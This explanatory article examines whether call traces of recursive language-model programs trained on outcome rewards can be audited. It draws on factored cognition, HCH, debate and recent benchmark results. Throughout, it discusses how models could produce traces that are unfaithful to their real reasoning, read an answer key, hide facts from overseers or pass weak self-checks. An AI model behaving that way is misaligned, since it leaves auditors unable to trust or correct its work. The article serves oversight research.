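# Auditing the call traces of recursive language-model programs trained by reinforcement learning

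## How recursive language-model programs work and what a call trace contains

In a recursive language-model program, a language model answers a question by writing code that calls language models, often copies of itself, on parts of the task. The top-level model, called the *root model*, splits up the task and returns the final answer. Each model call the code makes is a *sub-call*. Its input text is a *subquestion*, and its output text is a *sub-answer*. The user sees only the prompt and the final answer, but the software around the model can save what passed between the calls. This record, the *call trace*, looks like an account of how the system reached its answer.

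Developers now train recursive language-model programs by reinforcement learning, and they mostly reward the model for a correct final answer, so training does not directly reward an honest call trace. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, reads the trace to check whether the answer is sound, meaning that the recorded steps hold up and lead to it. The auditor also checks whether the model did anything it should not have done, such as opening a file that holds the answer key. Because an answer copied from the key is correct, a run can pass the first check and fail the second.

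### Why people build them

A language model can process only as much text at once as fits in its context window, which for GPT-5 is 272,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The quality of a model's answers tends to fall well before the text fills the window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026), first posted in December 2025, proposed a way around this limit, and much of the later training work has adopted its design.

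Their test on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, supplied 1,000 documents with each question, or between 6 and 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone could not take the input and scored zero. A recursive program with GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini on the sub-calls got 91.3% right, at an average cost of 99 cents a question. The recursive program also did better on input that fit easily into GPT-5's window. In another of their tests, OOLONG-Pairs, the task is to find every pair of users whose entries in a 32,000-token dataset meet some condition. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and the recursive program scored 58.0.

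The researchers had only prompted these models to act this way. Training improves scores further. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 across eight long-document benchmarks on its own, 46.1 when prompted as a recursive program, and 58.5 after training for the role.

In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues also ran the program with sub-calls switched off, leaving GPT-5 with only the code environment. The score fell from 58.0 to 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs, but only from 91.3 to 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus. So on some tasks the root model can do nearly as well using just code and its own reading, and on those tasks a trace full of subquestions is weak evidence that the subquestions produced the answer.

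### The loop

The code environment is a REPL, short for read-eval-print loop: a programming session, here in Python, that runs one block of code at a time and keeps its variables between blocks. The *harness*, the software around the model, connects the two. What Zhang and colleagues set out as their Algorithm 1 goes like this:

1. The harness opens a REPL and stores the user's whole prompt in it as a variable. It also adds a function that puts a question to a model and returns the reply.
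2. The root model receives a short description of the prompt in place of the prompt itself: its length, its first few characters and how to get at the rest.
3. The root model writes code, and the REPL runs it. The code can cut up the prompt, search it, launch sub-calls and keep the results in new variables.
4. The harness appends two things to the root model's history: the code, and a short description of whatever the code printed (again a length and a prefix).
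5. If the code has set a variable named Final, the harness returns its value to the user and stops. Otherwise the root model takes another turn at step 3.

The short descriptions in steps 2 and 4 do most of the work. If the root model's window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the root model gets at most *K/c* turns. With GPT-5's window and 4,000 tokens a turn, that makes 68. But each turn can launch any number of sub-calls, because the function that launches them is ordinary code and can sit inside a loop. Two lines are enough:

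```
for page in document:
    notes.append(llm_query("List every person named on this page: " + page))
```

If the document has 5,000 pages, this loop sends out 5,000 subquestions, which the code fills in from one template written by the root model. A loop over pairs of pages would send out about 12.5 million. The code stores the sub-answers in a variable, and the root model reads only a truncated version of what the code prints. More code may then count or sort the sub-answers and put the result into the final answer. A sub-answer can therefore affect the final answer without the root model ever reading it, and an auditor who looks only at the root model's own messages will miss it.

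Working versions differ from the algorithm in ways that affect what the trace records. In the original experiments, the prompt let the root model finish either by naming a variable to return, as in Algorithm 1, or by typing out an answer itself. In the version from the November 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the root model can finish only by setting a flag on an answer variable. That version also shows the root model up to 20,000 characters of printed output per block of code, rather than a short prefix. Its sub-calls have no REPL of their own and see only the text that the root model's code passes to them.

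### Other ways to delegate

Many earlier agents could also delegate work to other models. Zhang and colleagues describe a loop, Algorithm 2, that resembles a recursive language-model program but can do much less. It puts the prompt directly into the model's context window. On each turn the model picks one action: run code, search, ask a sub-model or finish. When the history outgrows the window, the harness compresses it. Because asking a sub-model is a separate action from running code, the model cannot write code that calls sub-models in a loop. It has to write out each delegated task itself, so it delegates only a few. It also has to write out the final answer word by word, which limits the answer's length.

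That older kind of agent is easier to read in one respect, because its whole history goes back into the model's prompt on every turn. Until the harness starts compressing that history, the transcript contains all the text the model was acting on, though not what any sub-models did. In a recursive program, no single call receives everything, so the reader has to work out what information each call was given.

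*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies models that call themselves with special tokens instead of code. The model writes an opening marker, the subquestion and a closing marker. The parent then pauses, and a fresh copy of the model starts with only the subquestion in its context. When the copy writes a return marker and an answer, the harness discards the copy's working and inserts the answer into the parent's text. In the basic version, the harness also removes the subquestion, so the parent resumes with the answer but without the subquestion. A variant keeps it. Calls run one at a time, and the model writes out each one itself.

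In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a recursive model's complete sequence from its visible context, a distinction that also applies to programs that delegate through code. The complete sequence contains everything that any copy wrote, including scratch work. The visible context is the part that one copy can read when it produces its next word. An auditor needs the complete sequence to know what happened and the visible context to judge whether a given step could have depended on a given fact.

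Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, also uses the code-writing design. Claude writes a script that launches tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The product's documentation recommends the feature partly because the user can read the script and run it again. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* gives a motive similar to the academic one: planning and executing in a single context window works well for many coding tasks but can break down on long ones.

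### The call tree and the saved record

A *call tree* links each model call, or *node*, to the calls it launched. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which trains agents that delegate to copies of themselves, describes the same structure as a tree of work. Safety researchers had hopes for trees of this shape before such programs existed, under the name factored cognition. Most trees in current experiments are shallow, with a root model and one layer of sub-calls. Deeper trees are possible when the harness gives a sub-call its own REPL, so that it acts as the root model for its part of the task. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to solve the first of four chained tasks and then hand the rest to a fresh recursive call, which does the same in turn, so the tree becomes a chain.

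*Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the code that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab maintain, includes an optional logger that records the run's settings, every turn of the root model and every sub-call. It can write these to a file that a small viewer displays. The resulting call trace contains the code, the subquestions, the sub-answers, the printed output and the final answer. If the program is run without the logger, there is no such record to audit.

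According to the same documentation, the REPL runs the model's code on the same machine as the harness by default. Code that runs there can in principle access things unrelated to the task. The maintainers consider this setup reasonable for simple benchmarking but advise against it in production, for which they offer isolated environments. In their paper, Zhang and colleagues call the best mechanisms for guardrails "highly underexplored".

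### One run from start to finish

To answer query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus, a program must name the winner of a beauty pageant held at the thirteenth anniversary of a township's yearly festival. The festival takes its name from a vegetable stew with fish and a salty condiment, and the anniversary also included a competition whose three winners all came from one province. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the program had 1,000 documents to look through, totaling 8.3 million tokens, and the run cost about 8 cents. The root model was GPT-5, which was prompted but not trained for the role.

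On its first turn, GPT-5 wrote a small search function and ran it with nine terms, printing up to five passages for each. Three of the terms, such as "beauty pageant", follow from the wording of the question. The other six are names that do not appear in the question, including "dinengdeng" (a vegetable stew from the northern Philippines), "bagoong" (the fermented paste that seasons it) and "Agoo" (a town in the province of La Union). GPT-5 guessed the stew and the town before reading any documents. An auditor can see the guess in the code but not how GPT-5 arrived at it.

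The search found a promising passage in one article. On the second turn, the code sent that text to a sub-call with a request for anything relevant to the riddle. The sub-call returned Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner, and the code stored the answer in a variable and printed it.

Two more sub-calls followed, which the researchers describe as confirmation. The first received the same article and an instruction to extract the year, whether this was the thirteenth year, the pageant and the winner's full name. It returned 2017, yes, Miss Agoo 2017 and Maria Camille Dalmacio. The second received only that line of output, with an instruction to drop any middle name, and returned "Maria Dalmacio". GPT-5 gave this as the final answer, which was correct.

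The whole call tree is a root with three sub-calls. The last sub-call was not given the article, so it only tidied a name and confirmed nothing. The one before it reread a source the program had already used, which could catch a reading error but would be unlikely to catch a wrong choice of article. Neither sub-call covered the three winners from one province. The answer therefore depends on one article and on GPT-5's opening guess. A reader can work this out in a few minutes from the trace, but not from the answer alone.

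Another failed run in the same paper bears more directly on whether a trace can serve as a record of reasoning. The root model was Qwen3-Coder, again only prompted, on an OOLONG-Pairs question. Its code sent the entries to sub-calls in batches for classification, grouped the results by user, built the list of matching pairs and stored it in a variable. According to the researchers, the program had its answer at this point. Qwen3-Coder then checked the list, started over, repeated the process several times and finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong, instead of returning the stored list. The subquestions and sub-answers in that trace record a sensible computation, but its result was not the answer the user received.

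### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Failures like that one are a reason to train models for the role. The simpler method is imitation training, in which one model learns to reproduce what a stronger model wrote. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 runs of Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks and discarded those that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. Each remaining turn of the root model became a training example, with the history so far as input and the root model's next message as the target. They left out the sub-calls because, they argued, answering a subquestion is ordinary work for a language model and the hard part is learning to act as the root. They also used a script to fix common formatting mistakes, such as misuse of the tag for a typed answer, which occurred in 16% of Qwen3-Coder's turns. After training, the student, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, scored 32 points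 on OOLONG, up from 24. The filters they describe are based on score, length and form. They don't test whether the sub-answers contributed to the result, so the student could have been trained to copy runs in which they did not.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts rather than on text to copy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the language model as the agent and whatever evaluates it from outside as the environment. The *policy* is the model regarded as a rule that assigns a probability to everything it might write next, given the text in front of it. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, here a whole run from prompt to final answer. The *reward* is the number the environment assigns to a rollout, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward rollouts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result.

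For their reinforcement learning runs, Zhang and colleagues use a method named GRPO with four rollouts for each training example. In its simplest form the method compares each rollout's reward with the average of its group,

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄)/4,

and makes the text of a rollout more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the four rollouts are correct. Each correct one then gets +½ and each wrong one −½, and that single number applies to everything the root model wrote during the run: the search terms, the subquestions, the idle checks and the answer. Text that the sub-calls wrote does not enter the update at all. Some recipes do give sub-calls a reward of their own, as Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, do for agents that delegate to copies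 of themselves. Under a pure outcome reward, two rollouts that both return "Maria Dalmacio" earn the same, even if one found the name in the article and the other had it from memory and sent out its subquestions afterwards.

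## Why decomposition was expected to make reasoning inspectable

Years before anyone trained a recursive language-model program, safety researchers argued that reasoning split into a tree of small questions would be easier to check than one long piece of reasoning. They mostly assumed that people, or models imitating people, would answer the questions. Their argument applies to models trained on outcome rewards only to the extent that it doesn't depend on this assumption.

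### Factored cognition and HCH

Ought's introduction *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought, a non-profit, tried the idea with human participants.

In an early talk on the project, Ought (2018) described the basic arrangement. A person receives a question in a *workspace*, where they can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. Each subquestion goes to a different person with their own workspace, who may ask further subquestions, so the work grows into a tree. Each person gets a short time, for example 15 minutes, and sees only their own workspace, the question they received and the answers to their subquestions. If something is too large to put in a question, such as a whole novel, people can pass a pointer to a stored copy. This also lets someone request the same operation on every item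 of a list without reading the list, much as the root model does with variables in a REPL.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Ought's board, had already described an idealised version. He called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) presents it under that name. In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that human would if they had the machine. Expanding this definition gives an endless tree of copies of one person, each consulting further copies about subquestions. Christiano proposed it in 2016 as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgment, though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

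Beth Barnes gave an everyday example on the podcast AXRP (2021). You want to decide where to travel, so one copy of you looks up flight prices, another looks up climates and a third looks up travel restrictions. Anyone who reads the subquestions can see what went into the choice and what was left out, for instance that no copy looked up hotels.

### Process-based and outcome-based systems

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought placed factored cognition within a wider distinction between *outcome-based* and *process-based* systems. In an outcome-based system, developers tune every component on one signal of how well the whole system performs. In a process-based system, they choose and train each component for its own role, and they trust the result because the steps make sense and fit together. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they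 understood its plan and its modules, even though they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from.

Many systems combine process supervision with outcome supervision. A question-answering system could use separate networks to write search queries, extract passages and summarise them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for that job. Stuhlmüller and Byun place WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web, between the two approaches because it learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers. A recursive program trained only on final answers is closer to pure outcome supervision. People can follow the harness's design, but nobody supervises what the root model puts into a subquestion.

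Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process rather than outcomes. For some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, developers can't collect outcomes to train on. And a capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually have an incentive to game it.

Ought also explained why dividing a system into components does little to show that people can interpret it. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, contains a network that looks like a model of the game's dynamics. DeepMind trained this network jointly with the others to predict and obtain reward, so it need not represent the game in any form a person would recognise. Developers can likewise start with a meaningful decomposition, such as a set of subquestions, and then train the whole system end to end on a global metric. According to Ought, this "messes with the meaning of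 the components", and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure towards outcome-based training, since training end-to-end nearly always improves whatever metric developers track. In both vision and language research, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist this pressure by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its parts, but the pressure seemed stronger to them.

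### Four conditions

Put together, the case that a reader can inspect such a system rests on four conditions:

1. *Completeness.* The record contains everything that shaped the answer, so nothing passes between calls off the record.
2. *Legibility.* A competent reader can understand each part.
3. *Faithfulness.* The answer depends on the parts in the way they read.
4. *Local faults.* If the whole is wrong, some part is wrong in a way that a reader can check.

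Isolating workers from one another was meant to make the record of their reasoning complete. Someone who works on a problem for a month builds up hunches that appear in no document. A series of strangers who work for 15 minutes each can't do that, and the software records what each of them saw at every step. Ought claimed that this leaves no "unobserved latent state" building up over time. Each person still thinks privately inside their own workspace, so the claim is about what accumulates between workspaces. A recursive program isolates its sub-calls in much the same way, but its root model keeps a history across many turns.

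Ought relied on small tasks and human writers to keep the reasoning legible. People write each subquestion for a stranger who has no other context, so private shorthand would fail. In the talk's examples, questions and answers were a sentence or two long. Ought thought that such short messages would make automation easier and reduce one class of security vulnerabilities, but that the right length was probably somewhat greater. A model trained to imitate these writers would pick up their style.

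The record of reasoning was expected to be faithful because each participant knew only part of the problem. Ought treated a participant's behaviour as a fixed function from the contents of a workspace to the next action. If someone sees only the sub-answers about flights, climates and travel rules, they can base their recommendation only on those and on general knowledge. People also tend to mean by a question what other people take it to mean, and an accurate imitation of them would do the same. Ought conceded that making thinking explicit changes how people think, and said it wanted to capture reasoning that people would endorse, even if it differed from their everyday reasoning. This concession does little to weaken the case for faithfulness, because no participant held the whole problem and the answer came from the tree, so the record did not have to describe reasoning that had happened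 elsewhere.

The hope that faults would be local rests on the same logic as a proof. If every answer at the bottom of the tree is true, and every person above draws a valid conclusion from the sub-answers they receive, then the top answer is true. So if the top answer is false, at least one person gave a false answer or drew an invalid conclusion. Ought applied this reasoning to safety, arguing that a bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. It called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than training on results.

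The logic establishes that a bad step exists, but not that someone looking at that step alone will notice it. Ought (2020) tested this with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, and backed the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges who had not read the review each rated a single step, and a tree passed only if every step in it passed.

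The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, and with the cut-offs that worked best, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. But Ought chose those cut-offs after seeing the data, and the results were sensitive to them. With the cut-offs Ought used to study errors, the method accepted 9 false claims. In 8 of those cases, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

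One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several parts of the review made their age clear (one of them is a college graduate), but no short quotation could show it. As possible fixes, Ought suggested rebuttals with explanations and larger trees with simpler steps, but had tried neither. The experiment was small and the judges disagreed a lot, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

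### Imitating people or earning their approval

Hubinger's comparison of training proposals shows how much work imitation was doing. Write Amp(*M*) for the procedure in which a human *H* answers a question with access to a model *M*. In *imitative amplification*, developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), then repeat with the improved model. If training were perfect, the process would settle where the two agree:

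*M* = Amp(*M*) = *H* consulting *M* = *H* consulting (*H* consulting *M*) = …

HCH is a limit that assumes infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. It is attractive because everyone in the tree is human. People can still make mistakes or follow a bad policy, but developers can choose and instruct them.

*Approval-based amplification* instead trains *M* to give the answers that earn the highest approval from Amp(*M*), whether or not Amp(*M*) would have given them. Hubinger shows that the limit is then, in general, no longer HCH. The tree now has models between the humans, and each model maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model, which in turn maximised the approval of a human with a still older one. Vouching for that tree would require understanding every model in it, and some may have learned to win approval with ideas that merely sound convincing.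 Hubinger also thought this training could make *M* more likely to hide facts during oversight, because it directly rewards fooling *H*.

Approval also had possible advantages. People often recognise a good idea they could not have produced, so approval might yield a more capable system, and a more helpful *M* might make the human a better overseer. Hubinger also notes a version of approval that does lead back to HCH, in which the human scores an answer by how close it comes to what they would have done before seeing it. This makes approval a form of imitation again.

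Training a recursive program with an outcome reward departs even further from imitation, because nobody has to approve the intermediate steps. Imitation trains the model to reproduce subquestions that people wrote, so it corrects a cryptic subquestion even when the final answer is right. With an outcome reward, a subquestion matters only through its effect on the final answer. As long as that answer doesn't get worse, the model loses no reward by asking subquestions about an answer it already had from memory, or by writing them in an abbreviation that its copies can interpret. An outcome reward doesn't necessarily encourage these habits, but it removes the support that imitating human steps gave to legibility and faithfulness. Completeness is less at risk because it depends mainly on the harness and the logger.

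Training a model to imitate another model restores only some of that support, because the steps it copies come from a model rather than a person. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way.

Researchers expected to have to trade some inspectability for competitive performance. In notes added to the 2018 talk, Ought explained that imitation was easier to present but that a competitive system would probably need reinforcement learning. Researchers later experimented with process supervision, which rewards individual steps, to try to recover some of the lost inspectability.

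### What distillation copies

Nobody can run HCH, and even modest approximations grow quickly. If each person consults two others, a tree 30 levels deep has over a billion people at the bottom. The proposed remedy was *distillation*, which means training a single fast model to answer as a small tree would, then building the next tree from copies of that model. On AXRP, Barnes described the first two rounds. You train one model to imitate you on small tasks. You then train a second to imitate you working with the first, where you assign it parts of a problem and combine its answers. The second model does in one call what previously took a tree of depth two, and each further round adds a level.

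Ought said explicitly that a model distilled this way copies the tree's input-output behaviour, not its individual steps. It could hardly copy the steps, since the full tree is exponentially large and nobody writes it out. The record of a distilled call contains only a question and an answer. Ought therefore treated transparency as a separate task, for which researchers might use interpretability methods to check that the distilled model behaves as the tree would have. Hubinger likewise has a human, assisted by a version of the model, inspect the model for deception during training.

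The tree was meant to produce training targets that were better than one person could supply and were reached by steps that people endorse. Without that purpose, the method can look circular, because the researchers split problems into steps to avoid training on bare questions and answers, which was hard to trust, and then trained on bare questions and answers. On that reading, people could inspect the tree that produced the data, but the model trained on it was as opaque as any other.

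Recursive language-model programs run their call trees, and the logger can save every call, so an auditor has more to inspect than the distilled systems would have provided. But any single sub-call can still replace a whole tree of calls, as a distilled model would. If the root model sends the whole problem to one capable sub-call and gets back a one-word answer, the complete trace contains almost none of the reasoning.

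### Whether hard problems split

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can factor hard problems well. He describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and points out that real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are trying to help. Someone has to know where to divide a problem and what information each part needs about the others, and that skill is scarce. Wentworth grants that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But a plan that relies on splitting everything fails if there is even one crucial subproblem that people can't split.

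As evidence, Wentworth cites an experiment in which people solved maths and programming puzzles in relay, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Another participant, commenting on *solving math problems by relay*, gave a milder account, saying it felt like coming back to a problem after a break without the right notes and spending time and effort working out what had already happened. Participants passed one problem down a line and did not have to divide it into a tree, so the experiment bears most directly on whether strangers can solve a problem through short bursts of work.

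Defenders of factored cognition replied that copies of one model, unlike office workers, share a goal and so have less reason for departmental politics. Designing a good protocol takes the same work for a thousand copies as for ten, whereas an organisation has to train every employee. They also argued that repeated amplification approximates trees far larger than any human institution. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and wanted people to test it, but he rejected the point about size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. At least one defender had predicted the relay's difficulties and remained hopeful about larger trees.

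Ought had identified hard cases from the start. One was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a student normally solves with concepts built up over the earlier exercises. Another was a puzzle that someone gives up on at night and suddenly solves in the shower. Ought had no clear answer for how people with 15 minutes each could replace that kind of learning.

The benchmark scores of recursive programs don't settle the dispute, because tasks such as OOLONG-Pairs tend to split easily. The doubt also matters to an auditor. If the hard step of a problem can't be split, a successful program has to do it inside a single call, and the subquestions around that call record only the easy parts.

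### Faults spread too thinly to find

Even when a problem can be decomposed, nobody may be able to find the mistake in the resulting tree. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*. They were testing debate, a scheme in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge follows one branch of the argument at a time. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments* and consider them a possible limit on amplification as well as debate.

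Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The debater can keep splitting the ranges in the same way. Nearly every small range contains no factor, so a judge who samples a few steps will probably find them all correct, as they would in an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They had more trouble telling the two apart in their physics examples.

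If a tree has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a reader who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If 1% of the steps are wrong, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 63%. They therefore conclude that random checks justify trust only when an argument is small enough for the checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could invalidate it.

An amplification tree can go wrong in a similar way, without any dishonesty, if the decomposition includes subquestions that the model can't answer but answers anyway.

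Barnes and Christiano also noticed that an honest debater's argument may not follow the reasoning that led the debater to the conclusion. An expert often knows an answer through intuitions built on long experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to justify those intuitions or build a longer argument without them, so the argument can be legible without being faithful to how the expert reached the answer.

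They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, but they thought one way forward would be to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, and another would be to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without checking it step by step. They also observed that debate is unnecessary when it is practical to check every step, because the debaters can write out the entire argument and a model trained to imitate a human can go through it. A call trace already exists in full, so a monitor could read every node instead of a sample, though longer runs would take more computation to check. This would catch a fault that is visible within its own node. It would not have helped Ought's judges with the high-school activists, because the evidence the judges needed was scattered through the rest of the review.

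## What outcome rewards do to the call tree

A monitor that reads every node can check only the work done in nodes. A root model can often delegate a step, do it in code or read the text itself, and training changes which of these it does.

Three research teams have trained delegating models with different rewards. Zhang and colleagues score the final answer and update the model only on what it wrote as root. Gandhi and colleagues score every node on its own subtask and can add a bonus when the calls that node launched succeed. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI trains a root model over *frozen helpers*, which answer sub-calls but do not change during training. The team also adds temporary rewards for running helpers in parallel and for finishing subtasks (*Kimi K2.5*, Kimi Team, 2026).

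### Rewarding only the final answer

In their November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, on short versions of six long-document tasks and tested both on eight harder benchmarks. In separate runs, they trained the same two models on synthetic tasks designed to resemble the eight benchmarks. The root and the helper shared the same weights, so each update also changed the model that answered the subquestions.

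| Model and training | Runs with any sub-call | Mean sub-calls per run | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, only prompted | 49.5% | 697.0 | 15.3 |
| + reinforcement learning, short tasks | 35.8% | 416.5 | 22.3 |
| + reinforcement learning, synthetic tasks | 55.9% | 1,031.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, only prompted | 43.2% | 87.3 | 46.1 |
| + reinforcement learning, short tasks | 42.4% | 214.1 | 48.5 |
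| + reinforcement learning, synthetic tasks | 45.2% | 27.4 | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B (Qwen3.8-27B + imitation, synthetic tasks) | 97.4% | 98.5 | 58.5 |

All the reinforcement learning runs rewarded task results, but some increased delegation and others reduced it. Training on short tasks cut the weaker model's mean number of sub-calls by 40% and more than doubled the stronger model's, although the stronger model delegated in about the same share of runs as before. Training on synthetic tasks raised the weaker model's mean and lowered the stronger model's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the short-task result to the starting models, saying that the weaker one learned to rely on code and the stronger one learned to fan out to sub-calls more reliably. The reversal on synthetic tasks suggests that the choice of training tasks also matters.

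The results differ widely between benchmarks. Nearly all of the stronger model's average increase in sub-calls after short-task training comes from CTC-Bench, where one task is to find every pair of contradictory claims in a million tokens. Its mean there rose from 644 sub-calls per run to 1,630, while its score slipped from 19.1 to 18.7. On OOLONG-Real, which asks about events in transcripts of a role-playing game, the mean rose by only 12 sub-calls per run, from 6.8 to 18.8, while the score rose from 33.3 to 46.6.

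The weaker model improved most on LongReason, where each short reasoning problem is expanded into several paragraphs scattered through a long background text. Training on final answers raised its score from 44.6 to 74.9 and reduced its sub-calls from 3.4 per run to almost none, which left almost no call tree to inspect.

A run without sub-calls can still be easy to audit. In one run on GraphWalks, a benchmark about large graphs, the trained root model found all ten parents of a node with one line of string processing and no sub-calls. Anyone can rerun that line and check the result. LongReason runs are harder to check because the problems are in prose. A root model that doesn't delegate has to solve them in its own messages or without writing down its reasoning.

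### Training with fake sub-calls

RLM-27B learned from demonstrations to delegate in nearly every run. To prepare the demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 example tasks from each benchmark, separate from the test questions, and several runs of the untrained model. Claude had to work out a program that could solve such tasks by splitting them up, then build a synthetic environment in which the same program would work on different material. For three of the eight benchmarks, the environment also replaced the sub-calls with a script that already had the answers to the subtasks.

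The synthetic version of BrowseComp-Plus, for example, uses a generated encyclopedia of imaginary people, towns and works of art. When the root model pastes an article into a subquestion, the script returns the relevant facts from that article. The script is designed to have some of the weaknesses of a real model. It accepts at most 64,000 characters, skips any documents after the eighth in a single call, and makes errors in roughly 3 to 13% of its judgements, depending on how much the call contains. It also shortens runs. On the ranking benchmark OBLIQ-Bench, an average RLM-27B run takes 229 seconds on the real task and 50 seconds on the synthetic one.

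The researchers then had a recursive program attempt the synthetic tasks with the solution program as a hint. They filtered the runs using the environment's score and a check by GPT-5-mini, which left 8,015 root runs. They added 1,465 sub-call runs for LongReason and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the combined set. The resulting model, RLM-27B, took 6.5 root turns per run on the real benchmarks, down from 18.4.

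Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, run on the same synthetic environments without the hints, raised the same starting model's average score by 6.8 points. The model still delegated in only 45.2% of runs, so the demonstrations explain RLM-27B's near-universal delegation better than the tasks do.

Fake sub-calls might be useful to an auditor because a root model that succeeds must have got its facts from the documents, either through the script or by reading them itself. The encyclopedia is imaginary, so the root model can't know its contents from memory, and the script answers only from the text it receives.

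A model that delegates in 97.4% of runs does not necessarily record its reasoning in that share of call trees. The demonstrations for LongReason taught the root model to find the scattered paragraphs and hand the whole problem to one sub-call. RLM-27B does this on the real benchmark, where it averages 1.0 sub-calls per run and the sub-calls write fewer than 500 tokens. The call tree therefore shows how the root model located the problem, but the solving happens inside a single sub-call.

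### Familiar programs and wrong sub-answers

Zhang and colleagues also studied where the programs their trained models wrote on unfamiliar tasks came from. They compared the root model's text in each test run with its text in training runs, using a token-overlap measure that is 1 when two texts use every token equally often and 0 when they share no tokens. Root models that kept the document outside their context window often wrote programs similar to ones that had succeeded in training.

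Two runs on OOLONG illustrate this. The task gives the model a list of general-knowledge questions without their answer types, and asks which of two types, such as "location" or "human being", is more common. In a training run, the root model divided 787 questions into batches of 20, had sub-calls label them, and counted the labels, using 41 sub-calls. For a test list of 6,374 questions, it wrote essentially the same program, which launched 321 sub-calls. Both answers were right. An auditor who has checked such a program once can recognise it later and concentrate on the sub-answers.

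The longer run also produced six labels of "country", which was not a permitted type. The root model tested the labelling on a few easy questions of its own, including who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. It judged the method sound, added the six to the count for locations and finished. The test was very weak evidence about whether the 6,374 real labels were correct. In training, a reward for the correct answer would have applied equally to this test and to the code that produced the count.

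The researchers checked the reliability of the sub-answers by scoring them on tasks with known correct labels. On the long OOLONG lists, accuracy was 81.7% before training and 83.7% after it. On the long version of OOLONG-Pairs, it rose from 83.9% to 89.3%. Training on short OOLONG-Pairs tasks alone raised the final score on the long version much more, from 0.18 to 0.72, so much of the improvement probably came from the root model's program. When a model trained on writing samples was tested on maths problems, its sub-calls were slightly worse at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones than before training. Their score fell from 70.0 to 67.3, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

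At 83.7% accuracy, about 1,000 labels in a list of 6,374 questions would be wrong. A comparison between two totals can still be correct despite that many errors, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that any particular sub-answer is correct.

The most telling failure comes from Pi, a coding agent trained for comparison. Pi delegates through a separate tool rather than from code, so it is not a recursive language-model program in the usual sense. On a short OOLONG file, it asked a sub-agent to count the lines labelled "numeric value" with a shell command, then did the same for "description and abstract concept". The replies were 12 and 1, and Pi answered that numeric values were more common, which earned full marks. On a test file eight times as long, it sent the same two requests, got the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which this time was wrong. The overlap between the two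 runs was 0.92, compared with 0.60 for the successful pair.

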